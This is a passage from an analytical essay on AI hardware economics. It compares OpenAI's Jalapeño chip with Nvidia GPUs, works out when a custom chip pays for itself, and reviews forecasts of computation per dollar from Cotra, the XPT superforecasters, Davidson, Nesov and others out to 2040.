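OpenAI also reports leads of 54 to 104 times, but these are much less meaningful. They compare the systems at the fastest speed per user that Nvidia's system had reached, and a GPU system runs that fast only when it serves very few people at once. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* adds that the lead in peak efficiency shrinks to about 1.5 times when the GB300 predicts several tokens at once. It also says that counting all the power a data centre uses narrows the gap, but by its own figures, 1.18 kilowatts for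 Jalapeño and 2.55 for the GB300, the gap would widen slightly.

OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan, Xie and Nanos, who wrote *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and checked that the answers were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips. They didn't run the full benchmark and saw no tests of agent work, which puts more strain on memory and software. They consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison than Blackwell, because Rubin and Jalapeño both use the latest generation of stacked memory.

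Jalapeño produced almost the same number of tokens per dollar of total cost as Rubin, but only Rubin used speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Shan and colleagues estimate that this makes tokens three to five times cheaper, so Jalapeño could produce more tokens per dollar than Rubin once it has the same feature. They attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to Broadcom's margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

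Jalapeño's arithmetic is hardly more efficient than a GPU's. A revised version of the chip performs 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 19 trillion per joule. One Rubin die of similar size, made on the same manufacturing process, reaches 15 to 19 trillion per joule. Jalapeño's gains seem to come from the rest of the design. Each group of cores has its own slice of memory nearby, and the chip loses less time to the fixed delays that slow a GPU when it has little work to do at a time.

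### When designing a chip pays

A company that designs a chip pays the design cost once and hopes to save money on every unit:

**Break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip**

If designing a custom chip costs $500 million and each chip saves $20,000, the company has to use 25,000 chips to recover the design cost. A gigawatt data centre holds about 256,000 Rubin GPUs, so one large site would be more than enough.

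The saving depends on how much work the new chip does:

**Saving per chip = (work relative to a GPU × GPU price) − price of the custom chip**

If a GPU costs $40,000 and a custom chip does 80% as much work for $12,000, the saving per chip is the $20,000 from the example. If the custom chip does only half as much work as the GPU, the saving falls to $8,000 and the break-even volume rises to 62,500 chips. At 30%, the company saves nothing at any volume. If the 80% chip arrives a year late and GPUs by then do 40% more work per dollar, the saving falls to about $10,900 and the company needs 46,000 chips to break even.

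Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialised chips become worthwhile at lower volumes when general-purpose chips improve slowly. In their model, a buyer can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of ever-better general ones. The specialised chip is the better choice if its initial speedup exceeds:

**Required speedup = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))**

Here λ is the yearly improvement of general chips, and T is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would pay for general ones. T gets longer as volume falls, because fewer chips share the design cost. With a design cost of $30 million, production costs of $50 per chip and a new general chip every four years, the break-even volumes are:

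| Speedup from specialising | General chips improve by 48% a year (2000–2004) | General chips improve by 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The general point still holds, but the low volumes in the last column rest on the unrealistic assumption that the buyer uses the same specialised chip for the whole of T. T is about 17 years for a twofold speedup and 81,000 chips, and 82 years for a hundredfold speedup and 15,000 chips.

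The model explains well why AI moved from CPUs to GPUs, but it also suggests that GPUs are harder to compete with today than CPUs were then. Computation per dollar on AI chips has been improving by 30–50% a year, much closer to the old pace of CPUs than to their more recent 8%. A custom chip with only a small lead over GPUs therefore needs a large buyer and has to be followed quickly by a better version.

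Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 for each line of code rewritten, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. This cost discourages buyers both from switching to a specialised chip and from switching back.

### Designing a chip in nine months

Faster design would lower the break-even volume, and AI may already be helping. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI's models helped engineers explore designs, check them and improve arithmetic circuits.

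The nine months cover only part of the project. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to the tape-out in November 2025, which they still consider extremely fast. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the nine months as the time from design to production, but high-volume production will not build up until 2027.

AI's measurable effect on the circuits was modest. OpenAI says AI made the matrix units 10% smaller and another set of arithmetic units 8% smaller. It is unclear how much time AI saved, because nobody designed the same chip without it. If AI tools halved the $500 million upfront cost in the example, the break-even volume would fall from 25,000 to 12,500 chips, and smaller companies could consider designing their own.

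AI also helps with software, which could matter more. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, engineers got three models outside the original plan running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code from human experts.

### Why most buyers still choose GPUs

Software is the best-known advantage of GPUs. Programmers have spent almost two decades building on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. vLLM and SGLang, the two main open programs for serving open models, usually support a new model on Nvidia's chips from the day it is released. Ibarra and colleagues report that the TPU's direct support for PyTorch, the framework developers use to write most models, was still in private testing in September 2026. Getting the first model to run well took hundreds of hours of engineering.

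Developers also design their models to fit GPUs. In *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, 龙 reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, calls the TPU an excellent chip but says it runs DeepSeek's models poorly because DeepSeek chose their dimensions to suit Nvidia's hardware. Patel thinks that designing models around the hardware in this way matters more than CUDA itself. The November tests suggest that engineers can overcome much of the problem, since the TPU was competitive on Muse Spark Open, a model designed for GPUs. A company with few engineers would still find it easier to buy hardware for which others have already done this work.

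A GPU is also a safer purchase when plans change. It can train a model one month and serve users the next, whereas Jalapeño can't train models. OpenAI therefore still depends heavily on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). If the owner no longer needs a GPU, many other companies can rent or buy it. Few other companies would want a chip that works only with its designer's own software, so its owner bears the full loss if demand falls.

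Nvidia releases new chips about once a year, and buyers get the improvement without paying to design a chip themselves. The gains can be much larger than the increase in peak speed. According to a SemiWiki summary of SemiAnalysis' tests, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, partly because the Blackwell racks used 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers.

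A custom chip has to keep pace with GPUs. Google can do so. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year. OpenAI is already working on its second and third generations, and will have to pay the design cost again for each one. Money alone doesn't guarantee success. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without establishing successful programmes.

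### Chips with a single model built in

Even companies that design their own chips have avoided making them too specialised. Reading prompts and writing answers strain different parts of the hardware, but OpenAI chose a single chip design for both. It did so because the balance between the two jobs changes during the day, and some chips would sit idle if each job had its own.

A designer could go to the other extreme and build one model's weights into the circuit. A weight that never changes can be part of the wiring, so the chip doesn't have to read it from memory. Multiplication also becomes simpler. To multiply a binary number by 5, for example, the circuit only has to shift it by two places, which multiplies it by 4, and add the original number. Because reading the weights limits how fast a GPU can write text for a single user, such a chip could be many times faster. It would still need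 ordinary memory for the KV caches, which differ between conversations.

Large models would need many such chips. If each weight took ten transistors, including its share of the arithmetic circuits, a chip with 100 billion transistors could hold 10 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would fill 100 chips, each with different wiring. The manufacturer could save money by putting the weights in one or two layers of wiring and using the same photomasks for the other layers of every chip.

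The greater problem is that the chip becomes useless once its model is obsolete. If a company replaces the model after one year but could have used a GPU for five, the fixed chip has to do five times as much work per year for each dollar of its purchase price to break even with the GPU. Bitcoin miners could accept single-purpose circuits because their hash function never changes. In AI, the best candidates for fixed chips are probably small models that stay in use for years, such as those that recognise speech in household devices.

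## Forecasts of computation per dollar

Many forecasts of AI progress depend on how much computation developers can afford, and therefore on how quickly it gets cheaper. Two forecasts from 2022 differed about fivefold on how much computation a dollar would buy by the middle of the decade, and the higher one was roughly right. How much a dollar will buy in 2040 depends mostly on whether designers keep getting more operations out of each transistor. If all the known mechanisms continue, a dollar spent on chips might buy about 24 times as much computation as in 2026. If transistor density and chip output both stop growing in 2030, it might buy only 10 times as much.

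### From a budget to a training run

Forecasters usually start from a simple product:

**Affordable training computation = spending × computation per dollar × share used for training**

Computation per dollar here means the number of operations that a dollar buys, after allowing for utilisation. For example, if a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and uses a tenth of it for its largest training run, at 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar it could afford a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations. Forecasters often multiply the number of operations by a factor for better algorithms and call the result effective computation.

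### Cotra's price forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation this would take. According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, the middle estimates ranged from 10²⁸ operations, based on all the computation a human brain performs before the age of 32, to 10⁴¹, based on the whole evolution of nervous systems.

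Cotra based the starting price on the cost of renting Nvidia's V100, about $1 an hour, and assumed that training used a third of the chip's peak speed. The V100 peaks at about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a dollar bought roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The starting point in Cotra's report turned out to be too pessimistic. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists three corrections that Cotra made in 2022. The A100, released just after the report, offered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the listed rental price. Utilisation had risen to about half. Together, these corrections raised the starting point 6- to 14-fold, and Cotra's forecast for 2025 became 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

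Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. This was a compromise between the slow progress of 2008 to 2018 and the faster trend before it, which had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology. Cotra also expected a one-time sixfold gain from designing chips for deep learning. Moving data accounted for 70–80% of a GPU's cost, so keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could make computation about three times cheaper, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that gain.

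In the model, prices level off after falling a millionfold over about 50 years, which would raise the number of operations a dollar buys from 1.5 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10²³. The higher figure is about 15 times what the cost of electricity alone allows on the most efficient CMOS chips, so reaching it would take much cheaper electricity, numbers with fewer bits or a different kind of hardware. Cotra mentioned optical and reversible computing as possibilities, but considered the price forecast solid only until about 2040. She had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts, and thought a specialist could easily change her mind.

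The calculation also depended on spending. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, with spending later capped at 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, a smaller share than the Manhattan and Apollo projects had cost. Between 2025 and 2040, spending would grow 100-fold and computation per dollar 64-fold, so the largest affordable run would reach about 2.4 × 10³¹ operations.

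### The superforecasters' slower decline

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. About 30 of them answered each of the questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
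| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ (2024) |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

Part of the gap in the first row arises because the tournament question was about a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for large buyers' discounts. Many participants also relied on an outdated Wikipedia table and forecast prices worse than those of chips already on sale.

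There are better reasons for the difference in halving times. The question did not cover gains specific to machine learning, such as those from using less precise numbers, so the superforecasters left them out. Some teams also expected the cost of computation to fall more slowly because of physical limits, a war over Taiwan or a shift of effort from arithmetic to memory. Cotra gave more weight to the chance that a new technology would take over.

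Small differences in these rates compound over time. From 2025 to 2050, a halving time of 2.5 years makes computation about 1,000 times cheaper, while one of 4.1 years makes it about 70 times cheaper. The forecasts of spending growth differ even more, at 1,000-fold and 8-fold. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI instead of 2050. Hadshar attributes most of this delay to slower spending growth and slower price declines, with spending accounting for more of it.

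However, the superforecasters did not accept the rest of the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median estimate was below 4%.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model calculates spending on the largest training run as the product of world output, the share of output spent on chips, and the share of those chips that the run uses. In the original settings these grow by 3%, 19% and 55% a year, so spending on the largest run grows about 1.9-fold a year. The model caps the run's share of chips at 10%, which slows the growth in spending sharply after about 2029.

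In Davidson's model, chips improve because companies pay for research, and they improve faster once AI can do part of that research. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed halving time for hardware prices, but the result depends on how strongly research raises efficiency. With the original settings, hardware improved very slowly until investment began to grow rapidly.

The feedback can also produce results that look physically impossible. John Crox updated the model's inputs in 2025, and in the new central scenario hardware efficiency rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation of the economy. If efficiency here means operations per dollar, the resulting level would exceed what the best possible CMOS chip could achieve at today's electricity prices. Companies would also have to design the new chips and build factories for them within those two years.

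### How the inputs fared

By 2023, newer data had shown that both price forecasts were inaccurate, and Hadshar concluded that Cotra's was certain to end up closer. Costs in 2026 support this conclusion. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large company pays about $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200. At half the chip's peak speed, a dollar buys 2.3 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations or 4.6 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations. Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ lies between these figures, while the superforecasters' is three to seven times too low. But a customer who rents the same chip at the posted price gets only 0.5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per dollar, so the choice between ownership cost and rental price matters about as much as the choice between forecasts.

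Cotra's forecast of spending was also closer than the superforecasters'. The largest known training run of 2025, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100s rented at the contract price of $1.70 an hour and running at half their peak speed, it would cost about $480 million. This is about half of the $1 billion Cotra forecast, but about 14 times the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024.

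Crox compared the growth rates in these models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses this review to explain why Cotra's dates now look too late. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on computation per dollar but far too low on algorithms:

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
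|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two numbers in its column. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error. Some of the rest arose because neither model allowed for longer training runs.

Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. The forecast relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate, reasoning that progress on a narrow test would be easier than progress towards transformative AI. Alexander replies that the test was an easy task with few improvements left, so researchers made faster progress on the most advanced models. The superforecasters'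 doubling time of 1.6 years implies 1.5-fold growth a year, which was closer to the measured rate but still only half of it.

The error in forecasting algorithmic progress explains only part of the change in dates. According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. In Crox's calculation, though, faster growth in computation and algorithms only moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox lowering the estimate of the computation required from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because AI systems could already do a small share of AI research.

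Hardware may also matter more over decades than these yearly rates suggest. Nesov argues that cheaper hardware remains useful as methods change, while most algorithmic gains apply only to the methods of their time. Similarly, a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after doesn't have 1,000 times as much fruit. If Nesov is right, compounding threefold yearly algorithmic gains over 15 years would greatly overstate progress.

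### Do such models simply assume Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model is little more than the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat the computation of evolution, so the biological estimates matter much less than the price trend.

Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date if Moore's law continues. Alexander also expects AI to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption would hardly matter.

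The reply is convincing for the next few years, because most of the growth in training computation currently comes from spending. The reply is weaker for later dates. Once spending reaches Cotra's cap, it grows by only about 3% a year, while computation per dollar still grows by 32%. Cheaper hardware then provides about nine-tenths of the growth in physical computation. Transistor costs have also already stopped falling at their old rate, whereas a meteor strike is very unlikely. So nostalgebraist was right that a forecast for 2050 depends heavily on the price trend, even though Cotra's ceiling keeps the model from extending that trend forever.

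### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov considers what happens when companies can no longer raise their spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. A site under construction in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with roughly 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 cluster, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year.

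Only a small part of the growth in the largest training system's computation comes from better prices. Nesov puts the full cost of a training system, including buildings and networking, at about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per Blackwell chip. The Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast, so computation per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year over two years. The cost of the largest system has to grow about 2.35-fold a year to supply the rest. The Abilene site costs $22–28 billion, so at that rate the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable by then.

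If spending levelled off in 2028, training systems would get faster only as quickly as hardware gets cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year. They would have become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

A commenter on the post, romeo, splits the recent price trend into its causes. With number formats held constant, operations per second per mm² of chip rose about 1.35-fold a year. Denser transistors contributed a factor of about 1.25 and better chip design a factor of about 1.1.

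For the years to 2045, assuming no human-level AI, romeo expects density to grow more slowly, at 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year. Operations per mm² would still grow about 1.25-fold a year, possibly helped by new ways of making chips. Area per dollar would grow 1.1-fold a year, because Nvidia's margin would gradually disappear and manufacturing would get about 5% cheaper each year. Operations per dollar would therefore grow 1.25 × 1.1, or roughly 1.4-fold, a year.

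The assumption about area seems too optimistic. Removing Nvidia's margin would cut the price of its chips to a quarter, by romeo's estimate, but that can happen only once and would lower the cost of a whole data centre by much less. Nesov makes a similar point and doubts that the cost per unit of area will fall at all, because wafers are getting more complicated to make.

Benjamin Todd argues that transistor density has kept growing because companies spent ever more on research, and that sales of AI chips will fund most of that research in future. If spending on those chips stops growing, he expects gains in hardware efficiency to fall to nearly zero, although sales of phones and other devices might support some research.

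Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling of density takes far more researchers than it used to, which supports Todd's concern. But a constant research budget would still fund new discoveries every year. Progress would probably slow over a decade or more, much as it does under Wright's law when output stops growing.

Nesov trusts the long trend more than any list of causes, because Moore's law continued even though it was always hard to predict what would sustain it. Much of the past trend may have consisted of one-time gains like those romeo counts separately. Nesov treats 1.4 as a starting point for discussion and accepts that the slowdown would be worse if price improvements stopped too.

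Extrapolating the past trend in computation per dollar is a reasonable way to allow for improvements that nobody has thought of, but it can't show that the trend will continue if its causes change. The old trend in transistor costs also lasted for decades before it broke.

Despite these disagreements, Nesov and romeo reach similar totals. Nesov multiplies 1.1-fold growth in investment by 1.4-fold growth in computation per dollar, while romeo multiplies 1.3-fold growth in chip output by 1.2-fold growth in efficiency. Both methods give growth of about 1.55-fold a year from 2028 to 2045, compared with about 3.5-fold before.

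### Three paths from 2026 to 2040

The same split can show how much each mechanism matters. The paths below estimate how much peak 16-bit computation a dollar of chip purchases will buy in 2040, relative to 2026. They use these assumptions:

- Density grows by 10% a year, as in imec's roadmap.
- Newer nodes raise the price of each mm² by 5% a year. This matches the step from 3nm to 2nm, when wafers became about 15% more expensive in roughly three years.
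- Designers get 10% more operations per second out of each transistor every year, which is romeo's estimate for Nvidia.
- The chip area produced grows by 30% a year. Each doubling of cumulative area cuts the cost of an mm² by 20%, the average learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips.
- Profit margins stay the same.

In the second and third paths, density and the extra cost of newer nodes stop rising in 2030. This assumption is pessimistic but not extreme. Epoch AI cites a 2022 industry roadmap that expected transistor dimensions to level off around 2028. In the third path, yearly chip output also stops growing in 2030.

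| Factor, 2026 to 2040 | Everything continues | Density stops in 2030 | Density and output growth stop in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | × 3.8 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Operations per second per transistor | × 3.8 | × 3.8 | × 3.8 |
| Area per dollar, from experience | × 3.3 | × 3.3 | × 2.1 |
| Area per dollar, from costlier nodes | ÷ 2.0 | ÷ 1.2 | ÷ 1.2 |
| **Computation per dollar** | **× 24** | **× 15** | **× 10** |
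| Average growth per year | 25% | 21% | 18% |

Losing density growth reduces the total by only a factor of 1.6, because the higher price of newer nodes would have offset about half the benefit of higher density. Losing output growth reduces it by another factor of 1.5. Progress on the third path slows more than the averages suggest. By 2040, experience adds only about 2% a year, and almost all the remaining progress comes from design.

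Design is also the input that matters most. Changing one assumption at a time in the first path gives these totals:

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Computation per dollar in 2040 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in operations per transistor | 0% | 20% | 6 to 80 |
| Learning rate | 10% | 30% | 13 to 48 |
| Yearly growth in density | 5% | 15% | 12 to 44 |

The number of 16-bit operations per transistor rose quickly up to the H100 and has hardly changed since, so recent history doesn't narrow the range of forecasts for chip design much. If that pause continues and transistor density and output also stop growing in 2030, computation per dollar would rise only 2.6-fold by 2040.

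Continued design gains would also require more energy savings. In the second path, each mm² performs 5.6 times as many operations per second in 2040 as in 2026. Energy per operation has to fall by about the same factor, or the chips need much better cooling. The estimated ceiling for CMOS allows this reduction, but designers could no longer rely on smaller transistors to achieve it.

On all three paths, computation per dollar grows more slowly than the 30–50% a year of recent chips, which also benefited from narrower number formats. Over the same 14 years, Cotra's halving time gives a 49-fold increase, the superforecasters' gives 11-fold, and romeo's growth factor of 1.4 a year gives 111-fold. Margins explain much of the difference from romeo. If the designers' profit also disappeared, making chips four times cheaper, the first path would reach 95-fold. A fall in margin from 70% to 40% would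 double each path's total and bring the first to 48-fold, close to Cotra's forecast.

Spending could affect the size of the largest training run more than the differences between these paths. The first and third paths differ by a factor of 2.4 after 14 years. At the pace Nesov describes, spending on the largest system grows by about that factor in a single year.

### If investment in AI chips falls

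Gains from experience depend on output, and therefore on continued investment. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. Rising rents and wafer prices suggest that demand was still strong in late 2026, although some developers had spare servers.

Lower output would slow the fall in production costs without reversing it. Suppose output halved at the start of 2027 and stayed there. In the first path, a year's output before the cut equals about 26% of all production to that point, so the industry would add 13% of that total each year. By 2040, cumulative output would have grown 2.8-fold instead of 39-fold, and experience would have raised area per dollar 1.4-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Even if density and design improved as before, the total gain in computation per dollar would fall from 24-fold to 10-fold.

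Buyers might see the opposite at first, because weak demand would force sellers to cut their margins. A fall from 70% to 50% would make chips 40% cheaper, the same reduction as six years of experience in the first path. The slower decline in production costs would become visible only later, along with any research cuts of the kind Todd worries about.

A fall in investment might be temporary. If AI hasn't become transformative by the early 2030s, Nesov expects a painful contraction then, followed by faster growth from a lower level. Chipmaking improvements also take many years to reach the market, so research that companies funded during the boom could still lower costs after spending falls.
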